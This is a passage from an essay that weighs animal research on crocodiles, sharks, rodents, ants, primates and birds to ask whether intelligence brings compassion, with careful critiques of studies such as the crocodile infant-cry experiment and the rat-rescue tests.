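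Crows and octopuses provide only limited evidence about compassion, because they evolved on the same planet, share a distant ancestor, and have not reached our level of intelligence. A believer in value convergence could say that their intelligence has not developed far enough for their values to converge. Animals might even need some care for others to become more intelligent. Human intelligence depends heavily on what people learn from earlier generations, while an octopus hatches without a parent and has to start from nothing. Perhaps no animal could build up science or law unless adults were patient with children for years. But that would only explain patience with the young of one's own family or group, and people have often shown this while treating outsiders with great cruelty.

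## Field studies and experiments on crocodiles and sharks

Unlike solitary octopuses, crocodiles and sharks often come across other animals in trouble, and frequently eat them. Both groups can learn, although popular accounts treat them as eating machines. Their ability to learn makes them relevant to whether intelligence brings compassion, because nobody expects compassion from an animal that can't learn. Crocodile mothers also guard their young, and some sharks keep the same companions for years.

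### Sticks, egrets and alligators

Egrets build their nests from sticks, which they steal from their neighbours and fight over in the building season. In January 2007 the zoologist Vladimir Dinets was watching mugger crocodiles, an Indian species, in ponds near Chennai where egrets nested in the trees. Large muggers lay in the shallows for hours with small sticks balanced across their snouts. When an egret stretched its neck towards one of the sticks, the crocodile lunged at the bird and just missed.

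In *Crocodilians use tools for hunting*, Dinets, Brueggen and Brueggen (2013) propose that crocodiles and alligators use the sticks as bait. (Crocodilians are the group that includes crocodiles, alligators and caimans.) The two Brueggens had worked for 13 years at an alligator park in Florida, where they regularly saw alligators floating below an egret colony with sticks on their snouts. They had also seen an alligator make a catch this way.

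Dinets watched wild alligators on two Louisiana lakes for a year to find out whether the behaviour followed the birds' nesting season. On each lake he compared a bird colony with a stretch of water one or two kilometres away, visiting weekly from March to July and monthly for the rest of the year. He saw alligators with sticks on their snouts only 11 times, always between 23 March and 10 June. At the colonies, the behaviour was more frequent in the six weeks when the birds were building nests than in the six weeks after (p = 0.035). During nest-building, it was also more frequent at the colonies than elsewhere on the same lakes (p = 0.03). Both p-values (the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference) are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not by much.

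Eleven sightings are very few, and the alligators may have picked up the sticks by accident. More sticks may float near a colony in spring because birds drop them, and an alligator may come up underneath one. Dinets saw almost no loose sticks in the water at the time, but he and his colleagues acknowledge that he could have missed some. They also report that at the zoo near Chennai, the behaviour seemed to depend on how many sticks were available, not on whether the birds were nesting.

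In *An experimental test of crocodilian stick-displaying behavior*, Rosenblatt and Johnson tested the idea by adding sticks to the ponds of four captive alligator populations during the nesting season. Two of the populations lived beside bird colonies. If alligators use sticks as bait, those living near birds should have displayed them more often. Most comparisons showed no difference, and in one, the alligators without a colony nearby displayed sticks more often. According to Black, in *Alligators Don’t Play Pick-Up Sticks to Lure Lunch*, most of the animals balanced a stick for a minute or less, and no bird came near them. The four displays that lasted more than ten minutes were all at sites with birds, as the bait hypothesis predicts, but four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

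Rosenblatt and Johnson warn that captive alligators are poor subjects for this question, since they live in unnatural crowds and keepers feed them. Luring is therefore unproven, though nobody has ruled it out. Even if alligators do lure birds, Dinets and colleagues don't know whether each alligator works out the method itself, copies others or acts on instinct. A crocodile could also learn that sticks bring birds without knowing that birds want sticks. If it did understand what the egret wanted, it would have a little cognitive empathy, the kind a swindler uses.

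### Hunting together, and play

Several observers have described crocodilians that seem to hunt as a team. In some accounts, a few animals drive fish towards others. In a 2023 report, Utkarsha Chavan and Manoj Borkar describe muggers in the Savitri River, in western India, that swam in circles around schools of fish while feeding. Live Science's *Indian crocodiles seen saving dog from feral pack attack* notes that people have seen similar behaviour in other crocodilians.

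Crocodiles that are each chasing the nearest fish can look like a team. Dinets (2017) argues that to demonstrate coordination, a researcher has to show that the hunters take account of one another's positions or actions and have not just gathered at the same food. In every reported case among reptiles, he says, observers have inferred coordination from how complicated the hunt looked. This is much weaker evidence than the three-dimensional tracking of octopuses and their fish partners. Creisler, in *Cooperative hunting in crocodilians*, quotes Dinets's admission that each of his observations, taken alone, is open to other explanations. Dinets finds it striking that independent observers describe such similar hunts. The similarity is some evidence of coordination, although people who expect teamwork may also describe what they see in similar ways.

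If crocodiles do coordinate their hunts, this is further evidence that they are intelligent. As with the octopus's hunts with fish, it is not evidence that they care about their partners.

Crocodilians also seem to play. Dinets (2015), in *Play Behavior in Crocodilians*, collected 17 possible cases in ten species, some from his own observations and others from publications, newspapers and people who work with the animals. A Cuban crocodile in a Miami zoo spent seven days picking up pink bougainvillea flowers, pushing them around and carrying them on its snout, while it ignored the leaves and white petals in the same pool. An American crocodile in Costa Rica swam for 20 years with the man who had rescued it. It rushed at him in mock charges and let him kiss it on the snout. Most of the cases are single observations, as Dinets says, and many have other possible explanations. A crocodile that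 spends half an hour snapping at water from a pipe may be playing, or the movement may trigger a feeding response that the animal can't complete.

In a Florida swamp, a group of otters pestered some young alligators for days, nipping their tails and splashing them. When an otter slipped down the bank, an alligator about a metre and a half long seized it across the chest and pulled it underwater. After about five seconds, the alligator raised its head and let the otter go, apparently unharmed. Dinets classes this as play, because play often consists of a serious action without its last step. The alligator may also have lost its grip, or found the otter too much trouble. Nothing in the event favours mercy over these explanations, although we might call it mercy if a person did the same. An observer who saw only the release could easily have taken it for compassion.

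### Mothers and their young

The best evidence of anything like care in crocodilians comes from mothers. According to *The evolution of crocodilian nesting ecology and behavior*, the mother stays close to the nest in every species except the Australian freshwater crocodile. When the young are ready to hatch, they call from inside their eggs and she helps them out. Later, if a predator seizes one of her young, she comes when it gives a distress call.

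A mother crocodile stops guarding her young after a few weeks or months, and may chase them away. Chabert, Colin and colleagues (2015), in *Size does matter*, investigated whether the calls of the young contribute to this change. Small crocodiles have higher voices than larger ones, so a mother could judge their size by ear. In the Okavango Delta in Botswana, the researchers played recorded calls to wild Nile crocodile mothers that were guarding nests or hatchlings. Seven of nine approached when they heard the calls of hatchlings about 30 centimetres long, and five of these came within a metre of the loudspeaker. When mothers heard the calls of juveniles two or three times that length, three of the seven tested did not move and two retreated.

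Chabert and colleagues then played groups of captive females artificial calls that differed only in pitch. More females approached the high-pitched call than the low-pitched one. They also preferred the high-pitched call to a steady tone without the rise and fall of a real call. However, the researchers could not tell which of these females had eggs at the time.

The mother may be concerned for her young, and not merely acting on reflex, even though a loudspeaker can set off her response. A recording of a crying baby can also bring a human parent running, and we don't conclude that the parent feels nothing. Small crocodiles are in more danger from predators than large ones, so a mother that cared about her young might well use pitch to decide which of them needed help. The experiments show what information she uses. To learn whether she wants the hatchling to be safe, we would have to know,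 for example, whether she keeps looking for one that has gone silent, or tries something else when her first attempt to protect it fails.

A mother crocodile's care, whatever its motive, covers few individuals and does not last. She may treat a young crocodile she defended one season as an intruder the next. This concern is narrower than value convergence predicts, and it may be very old. Birds are the closest living relatives of crocodilians. The two lineages separated more than 240 million years ago, and nearly all species of both look after their eggs or young. Chabert and colleagues think that adjusting care to the voices of the young may be ancient in this group, which also includes the dinosaurs. If care itself is equally old, ravens did not develop it as a result of becoming intelligent.

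### The infant-cry experiment

A crocodile that hears a young animal in distress may therefore come as a parent or as a predator. Thévenet and colleagues investigated whether crocodiles also respond to distress in the cries of distantly related animals, and which properties of the sound they respond to. They used one cry from each of 24 infants: six bonobos, six chimpanzees and twelve humans. The bonobos and chimpanzees were calling to their mothers in situations that ranged from begging to conflict with another animal. Six of the human babies were having a bath at home and six were being vaccinated.

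The researchers played these cries to four groups of 7 to 25 adult Nile crocodiles, each in its own pond at the zoo in Agadir. They set up the loudspeakers two days early so the animals could get used to them, and began each session an hour after the last visitors had left. Each group heard four to six cries per session. The researchers repeated each cry for 30 seconds and waited at least ten minutes before playing the next. They then used film of the session to calculate the proportion of crocodiles that had turned their heads towards the loudspeaker or moved towards it.

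The crocodiles' response did not differ significantly between the cries of bonobos, chimpanzees, babies being bathed and babies being vaccinated (p = 0.173). The cries of some vaccinated babies and some bonobos seemed to attract more crocodiles, but the experiment used so few cries that it could easily have missed a modest difference or produced a spurious one.

The researchers found a clearer pattern when they ignored the categories and compared the sounds. They measured 18 acoustic properties of each cry and looked for the combination that best predicted the crocodiles' response. More crocodiles responded to cries that were rough, with irregular vibration and a lot of noise mixed into the tone, and to those with more energy at high frequencies. Pitch did not predict their response. In many mammals, the voice becomes rougher as distress increases. The researchers combined the relevant properties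 into a score for each cry, and cries from more stressful situations had higher scores (p < 0.01).

The link between the crocodiles' responses and the infants' distress is therefore indirect. Crocodiles responded more to rough cries, and rough cries came more often from infants in stressful situations. The researchers checked the acoustic result by resampling their data 1,000 times, but 18 properties is a lot to test on 24 cries, and repeating the experiment with new recordings would be useful.

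The experiment also lacked a control sound. The researchers played only cries, so we cannot tell whether a rough noise from a pump or a saw would have attracted the crocodiles just as well. They left out other sounds because they had few animals and because they thought that crocodiles, which they call "particularly intelligent", would soon learn to associate the loudspeaker with strange noises. They also point to earlier experiments in which young Nile crocodiles approached the calls of other young crocodiles but ignored frog calls. This makes it less likely that crocodiles approach every sound, but frog calls are a poor substitute for a rough noise with no distress in it.

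Thévenet and colleagues think the response is probably innate because crocodiles in the zoo had never been able to connect a cry with a baby close by. I find this less convincing, since a zoo open to families presumably has crying babies in it on most days, even if the crocodiles can't reach them.

The animals' behaviour near the loudspeaker suggests that most were hunting. Some approached underwater, as crocodiles do when stalking prey, and some tried to bite the loudspeaker. But others swam on the surface and stopped a few tens of centimetres away with their snouts pointing at it. Both sexes responded, though the researchers could not reliably tell the sex of each animal. *Nile crocodiles found to respond to baby cries* (2023) reports that one crocodile, presumably a female, swam to the loudspeaker and turned to face the others, much as a mother does when protecting her young. The cries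 of young crocodiles have much in common with those of apes, so she may have taken a human baby's cries for a hatchling's, or she may have been guarding a meal.

### Do crocodiles judge distress better than people?

Thévenet and colleagues compared the crocodiles with people who, in an earlier experiment, had listened to the same cries and rated how distressed each infant sounded. The people relied mainly on pitch, so they gave the highest ratings to bonobo infants, which have very high voices, even though some were only begging from a nearby mother. The crocodiles did not make this mistake, and the researchers conclude that the features crocodiles respond to are probably more reliable signs of distress across species.

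News reports went further. The headline of ExplorersWeb's *Bad News* states as fact that hungry crocodiles sense stress in infants "Better Than Humans". Scimex's *Crocs may be better than humans at recognising a baby's cries* and The Independent both use "may", and The Independent attributes the idea to the researchers. The Natural History Museum's *Crocodiles might understand how upset ape babies are* is more careful and suggests only a limited ability to understand our emotions.

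The comparison can't support the stronger headlines, because people answered a question about distress, while crocodiles turned their heads or swam. How readily the crocodiles responded may have depended on hunger, their neighbours' behaviour or how well they could hear the sound. Crocodiles hear high frequencies poorly, and bonobo cries contain frequencies of up to 10 kilohertz. The researchers suggest that this could explain why the cries of vaccinated babies tended to attract more crocodiles. Poor hearing at high frequencies might keep crocodiles from being misled by those sounds, but it wouldn't make them better judges of distress.

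No one had an independent measure of how distressed the infants were. The researchers inferred it from the situation, and they call their division of the ape cries into high and low arousal arbitrary. People also did reasonably well. They rated the babies in the bath lowest, and the acoustic score that best predicted their ratings was higher for cries from more stressful situations, as was the crocodiles' score. Their clear mistake was about bonobos, which few people look after. With a baby they know, pitch is a useful guide, because human infants cry at a higher pitch as their distress increases.

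A crocodile could rank cries perfectly without knowing that there was an infant, or that it was suffering. A rough, urgent sound may attract it as the smell of blood attracts other predators. The experiment gives no evidence of affective empathy, and the crocodiles' behaviour doesn't require cognitive empathy either. It does illustrate how the same signal can serve opposite purposes. A cry indicates that a small animal is nearby and probably can't defend itself. A parent can use this information to protect the animal, and a predator can use it to find prey, so a more sensitive ear would help both.

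### Three muggers and a dog

The Indian report on group fishing also contains the best-known claim that crocodiles feel empathy. A pack of feral dogs had chased a young dog into the Savitri River. Three adult mugger crocodiles were close enough to eat it, but instead they touched it with their snouts and seemed to nudge it away from the waiting pack, to a place where it could climb out. Chavan and Borkar interpret this as empathy for the dog. Duncan Leitch, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science that there was little evidence that crocodilians could feel empathy for other species, and that the researchers might be seeing the animals from too human a perspective.

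Muggers do eat dogs, so there must be a reason these three did not eat this one. They may have eaten recently and not been hungry, since a crocodile uses far less energy than a mammal of the same size and can go for weeks between large meals. They may have been touching the dog with their snouts to find out what it was, since crocodilians have extremely sensitive skin around their jaws. Or they may have been playing, like the alligator that let the otter go.

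The event looks like a rescue because of the direction in which the dog went, and none of these explanations accounts for that. But a frightened dog in a river is already trying to reach a bank, and it would avoid the part where the pack was waiting. If three crocodiles bumped into it from behind while it swam, an onlooker would think they were pushing it to safety. The same onlooker might have thought they were hunting the dog, or might not have thought the event worth recording, if they had bumped it into the middle of the river.

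The same report suggests that muggers are attracted to the marigold garlands that mourners drop into the river, perhaps by their colour and antibacterial properties. The crocodiles had been seen near the flowers but never touching them. Being in the same part of the river is weak evidence of attraction, which is a reason to be careful with what the report says about the dog as well.

A single event can't distinguish empathy from the other explanations, but repeated observations might. It would help to know whether muggers push dogs towards the bank more often than they push floating logs there, whether they do so when they are hungry, and whether they choose the safe side when the dog is trying to swim to the dangerous one. Researchers have varied the circumstances in this way in controlled helping tests with several birds and mammals. Until someone does the same with crocodiles, the story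 of the dog is enough to justify looking for compassion in them, but it is weak evidence that they have it. We can't be confident that they lack it either. *Welfare of Farmed Crocodilians* describes friendly behaviour between crocodilians as very under-researched, and animals that lie still for most of the day and hunt mainly at night could have social habits that nobody has noticed.

### Sharks that learn from other sharks

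The ancestors of sharks separated from ours more than 400 million years ago, long before those of crocodiles did. Sharks show even more clearly than crocodiles that an animal can have a social life without looking after others.

In 2013, Tristan Guttridge and colleagues tested whether young lemon sharks in the Bahamas could learn from one another. To get food, a shark had to enter a start zone and then touch a target. The researchers trained some sharks to do this, then put untrained sharks in a pen with either a trained shark or another untrained one. Each observer then had to do a similar task alone. Those that had spent time with a trained shark completed more trials and touched the target more often. The untrained companions were an important control for the effect of simply having company.

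The observers may only have followed the trained shark to the right place and remembered where it was. Still, they used another animal's behaviour to solve a problem and kept what they had learned when it was gone. This is modest intelligence in the sense used here, and it depended on paying attention to a companion.

Some sharks also prefer particular companions. Yannis Papastamatiou and colleagues (2020) used acoustic tags to follow grey reef sharks around Palmyra, a Pacific atoll. The sharks spent their days in groups, spread out at night and came back together in the morning, and some pairs were still associating after four years. The researchers think staying together may help the sharks find food, because each can watch where the others go. The group would then be useful to all its members even if none of them cared about the others. In blacktip reef sharks around the island of Moorea,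 Johann Mourier and Serge Planes (2021) found that family relationships did not predict which sharks spent time together. A preference for relatives is one of the simplest ways evolution could produce concern for others, and these groups apparently formed without it.

No known shark cares for its young after birth or hatching, but mothers of some species do a great deal for them before that. A lemon shark carries her pups for about a year and feeds them through a placenta. Some females return more than a decade later to give birth in the sheltered nursery where they were born. The mother then leaves, which may be good for the pups, because larger lemon sharks sometimes eat smaller ones. Unlike a crocodile mother, who protects her young by staying with them, a lemon shark protects hers by choosing where to leave them, so she doesn't have to recognise that another animal needs help.

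Sand tiger sharks begin killing before they are born. The mother has two uteri, each with several embryos. The first embryo in each uterus to grow large enough eats the others, then lives on unfertilised eggs that the mother keeps producing. She usually gives birth to two pups, each about a metre long. Demian Chapman and colleagues (2013) examined the DNA of 15 mothers and their litters, and estimated that nine of the mothers had conceived with more than one male. The victims are therefore often half-siblings of the survivor. In three litters, the winning pups all had the same father, although other males had also fertilised eggs.

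Darwin could have used the sand tiger shark instead of his hive-bees, because almost every adult sand tiger began life by eating its siblings in the womb. An embryo has had no chance to learn any other way to live, and it makes no choice that we could call cruel. Its behaviour is good evidence that natural selection can favour killing one's closest relatives, but almost no evidence of how an adult shark, which has a much more developed brain, would respond to another shark's distress.

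### Neuron counts and the missing predator

Crocodiles and sharks can be sensitive to what other animals do, and even to signs of distress, but there is no clear evidence that they feel compassion. This counts against the idea that paying attention to others leads animals to care about them. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because neither animal is very intelligent compared with the apes and crows that prompted the question.

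The number of neurons in a brain is a rough guide to how much it can process. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) combined neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*.

| Animal | Body weight | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Nile crocodile | 90 kg | 83 million |
| Asian water monitor, a large lizard | 3.9 kg | 78 million |
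| Golden hamster | 168 g | 84 million |
| King quail | 44 g | 80 million |
| Goldcrest, a tiny songbird | 4.5 g | 164 million |

On average, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many brain neurons as reptiles of the same weight. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly a thousand times as many as the crocodile's. Some sharks and rays have evolved relatively large brains, but Kverková and colleagues found too few neuron counts for fish to say whether these larger brains have more neurons.

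Neuron counts don't measure intelligence. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that living reptiles communicate in complex ways, navigate over long distances, and match birds or mammals on some cognitive tests, all with comparatively few neurons. In birds and mammals, the number of neurons also tends to rise with body size, so a higher count may partly reflect a larger animal. The table therefore doesn't show that crocodiles and hamsters have similar minds. But the thousandfold difference between crocodiles and humans is a reason to be cautious about using one as a model of the other.

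Care for the young does not seem to depend mainly on processing power. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, about six times as many as a Nile crocodile, although most of them are in its arms. Yet the crocodile guards its hatchlings, while the octopus dies too early to do so. How long the mother lives, what threatens the young and what she inherited from her ancestors seem to matter more. The comparison counts against the view that animals must become very intelligent before they can protect others, and also against the view that protection appears automatically once they do.

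A believer in value convergence can again reply that these animals are not intelligent enough. To answer that, we would need an animal with a crocodile's way of life and an intellect like ours, and none exists. The most intelligent predators we know, such as killer whales and people, live in families, depend on each other for years and share food, so they raise the same difficulty as crows and apes. We also cannot find out what an equally intelligent solitary hunter would want by imagining a cleverer crocodile.

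## Experiments on which animals help others

It remains unclear whether the three mugger crocodiles meant to help the dog, because nobody could repeat the encounter with one detail changed. Experiments on helping make such changes possible. Researchers put an animal where it can free, feed or assist another at little or no gain to itself. They then remove one thing at a time, either the other animal, its need, or a reward the helper might be hoping for, and see whether the helping stops.

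Without such controls, researchers can easily mistake a habit for kindness. In one experiment, brown capuchin monkeys passed tokens to another monkey in the next compartment, but they also did so when the compartment was empty, as long as they could see the apparatus. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* therefore does not count this as helping. Researchers also have to check that the animal isn't just curious about the equipment, looking for company or expecting a share of the food.

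### Rats and trapped companions

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and two colleagues at the University of Chicago reported that rats will free a trapped companion. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one of each pair in a clear tube inside an arena and let the other roam around it. The free rat could open the tube by pushing over its door, which took some effort. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do this, taking about a week on average. When the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did.

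The researchers tested whether the free rat wanted company more than its companion's relief by changing the tube so that it opened into a separate arena, where the two rats could not meet. Nine rats went on opening the door for a cagemate for about four weeks but stopped when the tube was empty. This is good evidence against the company explanation, though all nine had first spent 12 days in the original set-up, where opening the door brought them a companion.

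In another version, the arena held two tubes, one containing the cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both about equally quickly, and the released rats ate an average of 1.5 chips. The researchers call this sharing, but the free rat may have been too slow to eat everything before its companion arrived.

Researchers still disagree about the motive. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, taught rats to open the door before any companion was inside, so they would already know how during the test. The rats then opened it sooner and more often when a cagemate was inside than when the tube was empty. This confirms that the companion matters to the rat, but a rat that wanted company would behave the same way. In similar experiments on mice, Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019) describe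 the goal of the behaviour as unclear in *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes*. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* attributes the behaviour to the mice's interest in the tube.

The Chicago group then gave white rats the chance to free either other white rats or rats of a black-and-white strain from the tube (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*).

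| Experience of the free white rat | Rat in the tube | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with a white rat | That white rat | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with a white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with a black-and-white rat | That black-and-white rat | 5 of 7 |
| Lived with a black-and-white rat for about two weeks, then with a white one | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
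| Grew up with black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |
| Grew up with black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |

White rats raised with a black-and-white strain did not help other white rats, except for one, which was also the only one that had been with other white pups after its eyes opened. Most ordinary white rats helped black-and-white strangers after living for about two weeks with a single rat of that strain. Singer's expanding circle of concern depends on reasoning, but these rats expanded their circle, if they felt concern at all, without becoming more intelligent. Age may also matter. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which adolescent rats treated outsiders as generously as their own group, while adults did not.

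The samples are small, and the fostered rats were unusually anxious, which may have made them slower to act. The results also don't rule out that the rats opened the door for company, because a rat may prefer the company of a familiar strain. Rats that did not learn to open the door fought more with the other rat once it was out. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that the helpers wanted to end the trapped rat's distress. In the 2011 report, the researchers had allowed that the helpers might have wanted to end their own distress. One test would be to give the free rat an exit to a quiet, dark compartment, because a rat that only wanted to feel better would probably leave.

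### Unconscious mice and buried ants

Early in 2025, several research groups reported that mice care for unconscious companions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, observed mice with anaesthetised companions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* reports that the conscious mouse pulled on the other's tongue in more than half of cases. When the researchers placed a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the pulling removed it 80 per cent of the time. Mice that received this attention tended to wake sooner, and the helper stopped once its companion woke.

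Other groups looked for the mechanisms. Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, saw intense grooming around the face and mouth, and found that the medial amygdala, a part of the brain, registers when another mouse is unresponsive. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* shows that pulling an anesthetized mouse's tongue wakes it early by activating a nerve pathway to a region that rouses the brain. When the researchers blocked this pathway, the mice no longer woke early.

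None of this shows that the helper intends to wake its companion. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, warns against reading the behaviour in human terms. One of the researchers told OPB (*Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates*, 2025) that the behaviour must be instinctive, because the mice had never met an unconscious mouse before. The mice also treated dead mice this way for a time, as an animal responding automatically to a limp body would. This doesn't rule out an intention to help, since paramedics also work on people who turn out to be dead.

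Mice gave more of this attention to familiar companions than to strangers. The neuroscientist James Burkett told OPB that this preference shows they were not acting by reflex. The argument isn't conclusive, because a familiar smell could trigger a reflex.

Ants also rescue selectively. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* recounts an 1874 report by the naturalist Thomas Belt, who put a small stone on an army ant in Nicaragua. Some of its nestmates bit at the stone and others pulled the ant's legs until it was free. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread, half buried them in sand and put groups of five ants nearby. The five dug away the sand, carried it off and bit at the thread itself, but only if the victim came from their own colony.

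Simple signals can set off at least part of such a rescue. Leaf-cutting ants dig towards nestmates that make a scraping sound, according to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a 2021 review. In one species of fire ant, the signal is mainly carbon dioxide from the buried ant's body, so the victim doesn't have to call for help. Such signals less easily explain how an ant directs its bites at a thread, and the ants may know more about the trap than about the victim.

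An ant's brain has perhaps a quarter of a million neurons, compared with about 200 million in a rat's. Animals therefore don't need much intelligence to carry out a rescue, even one that takes several steps and requires them to tell friends from strangers. Rats may still free their companions for different reasons than ants do, but we can't know that from the rescue alone.

### One task for fifteen primates

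If intelligence tends to bring concern for others, more intelligent species should help more. Nobody could check this for a long time, because researchers gave each species a different task, and small changes in a task can change the result. Burkart, Allon and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, chimpanzees and human children (*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, 2014).

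The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the cage, with a handle and a food bowl. Pulling the handle brought the board within reach, but the board slid back as soon as the animal let go. In training, the bowl was close enough to the handle for an animal to pull with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the researchers moved the bowl more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so an animal that pulled could feed only its companions. To do so, it had to leave the place nearest the food, go to the handle and hold on while another animal ate.

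Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials, with occasional easy trials in between to check that the animals were still interested in food. On other days the researchers ran control sessions, in which they touched the empty bowl with a stick to see whether the animals would pull just to play with the board. They scored each group on its last two test sessions, after the animals had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling brought them nothing. The score was the percentage of trials in which an animal delivered food, counting only deliveries by animals that pulled more often in test sessions than in control sessions.

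Groups that kept delivering food then took another test, in which no animal could get at the bowl. An animal that pulled because it couldn't resist the sight of food should have kept pulling, while one that pulled to feed others should have lost interest. Burkart and colleagues report that even the small-brained callitrichids, the family of marmosets and tamarins, understood the task and passed the controls.

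They then looked for the feature of a species that best predicted its score. They compared statistical models using a measure called AICc, which improves when a model fits the data more closely and worsens when it uses more terms. The best model contained only *allomaternal care*, which is care of infants by anyone other than the mother. The table shows how much worse other single explanations performed.

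| Explanation | Gap behind infant care, without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A model with a gap of Δ has e^(−Δ/2) times the support of the best model. For brain size with humans excluded, this is e^(−9.95), or about 1/21,000. On its own, brain size was weakly related to helping, but species with larger brains tended to help less, the opposite of what value convergence predicts. This relationship was no longer significant when the model also included infant care.

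Humans fitted the same pattern as the other primates. The researchers tested three kindergarten groups in Zurich without teachers in the room, so that the children would not try to please an authority. The children's score was within one standard deviation of the score predicted from the relationship between infant care and helping in the other species. Humans have by far the largest brains in the sample, but this evidence suggests that shared childcare explains their helpfulness better than brain size does.

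The sample included common marmosets, lion tamarins and cotton-top tamarins, which may all be helpful because they inherited helpfulness from one ancestor. If so, they are not three independent cases. Burkart and colleagues therefore used a form of regression that accounts for similarity between close relatives by giving their agreement less weight. In most of their models, this correction made little difference.

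However, it could not make up for the small number of independent cases. As *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out, all the cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans were callitrichids, so extensive shared care may have evolved only twice among these 15 species. Eleven of the species were also represented by a single group, which may not be typical of its species. Even among marmosets, helping varies with the make-up of the family. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found less helping in groups with more female helpers.

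Shared care could plausibly have this effect because a marmoset that helps to raise another's infant has to look for chances to feed it, so natural selection would favour animals that give without waiting for a request. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive family members may give away up to 80 per cent of the food they get in food-sharing tests. Burkart and colleagues suggest that our ancestors began to share childcare after moving to the savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. The resulting readiness to help may have turned the intellectual skills of an ape into human teaching, language and collaboration. If so, concern for others helped to produce human intelligence, which is the reverse of what value convergence predicts. This claim is also more specific than Doctor and colleagues' idea that care drives intelligence, because here "care"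 means looking after somebody else.

The task did not measure compassion, though, because the animals were not hungry, the food was a treat, and none of them was in distress. Burkart and colleagues deliberately studied unprompted giving, and they accept that other great apes may respond to signs of need.

### Parrots and ravens

Birds provide another test of both explanations. Grey parrots and ravens are both highly intelligent, and both normally raise their young in pairs without helpers. If either intelligence or shared care fully explained helping, the two species should behave alike.

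Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern put two parrots in neighbouring compartments. One had tokens, which it had learned to exchange for food, but could not reach the experimenter, while the other could reach the experimenter but had no tokens. As controls, the researchers left the next compartment empty or blocked the partner from making the exchange. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that grey parrots passed tokens to their partners, whereas blue-throated macaws did not help.

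Ravens can learn to use tokens too, and the ravens that chose a tool for later use seemed able to anticipate what an object would be good for. Yet *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, a 2015 study, found that ravens generally didn't give useful tokens to other ravens when they had nothing to gain. The birds were not fully grown, so adult ravens with a long-term partner might be more generous. But *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* cites three studies in which ravens showed no tendency to help.

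The apparent difference between these two clever birds depends partly on the task. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, let eight grey parrots choose between a token that brought food for both birds and one that brought food only for the chooser. The chooser lost nothing by feeding its partner, yet the parrots did not favour the generous token when the same bird always chose. They may not have understood the choice. A bird has to remember which token produces which pair of rewards, and *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes this as harder than handing a token over.

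Results for azure-winged magpies, which raise their young with helpers, are similarly mixed. The magpies provided food for others in a group task, as the theory of shared care predicts, but did not help when they had to pass tokens. Meerkats also raise their young together but have failed a test of helping. Shared care may make a species more likely to help, but it does not guarantee helping, and grey parrots have helped others even though they do not share the care of their young.

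Some helping requires intelligence. In *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, a few birds gave their partner a tool it could use to get food. To do this reliably, a bird has to work out which tool fits the partner's problem. A less intelligent bird with the same good will might hand over the wrong tool and so look less kind in an experiment.

### Chimpanzees at home and at the border

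Results with chimpanzees vary widely. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, mothers and offspring chose the option that rewarded both animals 79 per cent of the time. When only one animal could get food, they preferred to feed themselves. In other experiments, chimpanzees gave a partner a tool when the partner asked for one, but rarely did so if they could use the tool themselves.

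Some of the disagreement about which animals help others comes from how the experiments are designed. House, Silk and colleagues (2014) note in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* that most procedures remove features of ordinary social life, such as the freedom to choose a partner. A chimpanzee may therefore refuse to feed the animal in the next cage because it dislikes that animal.

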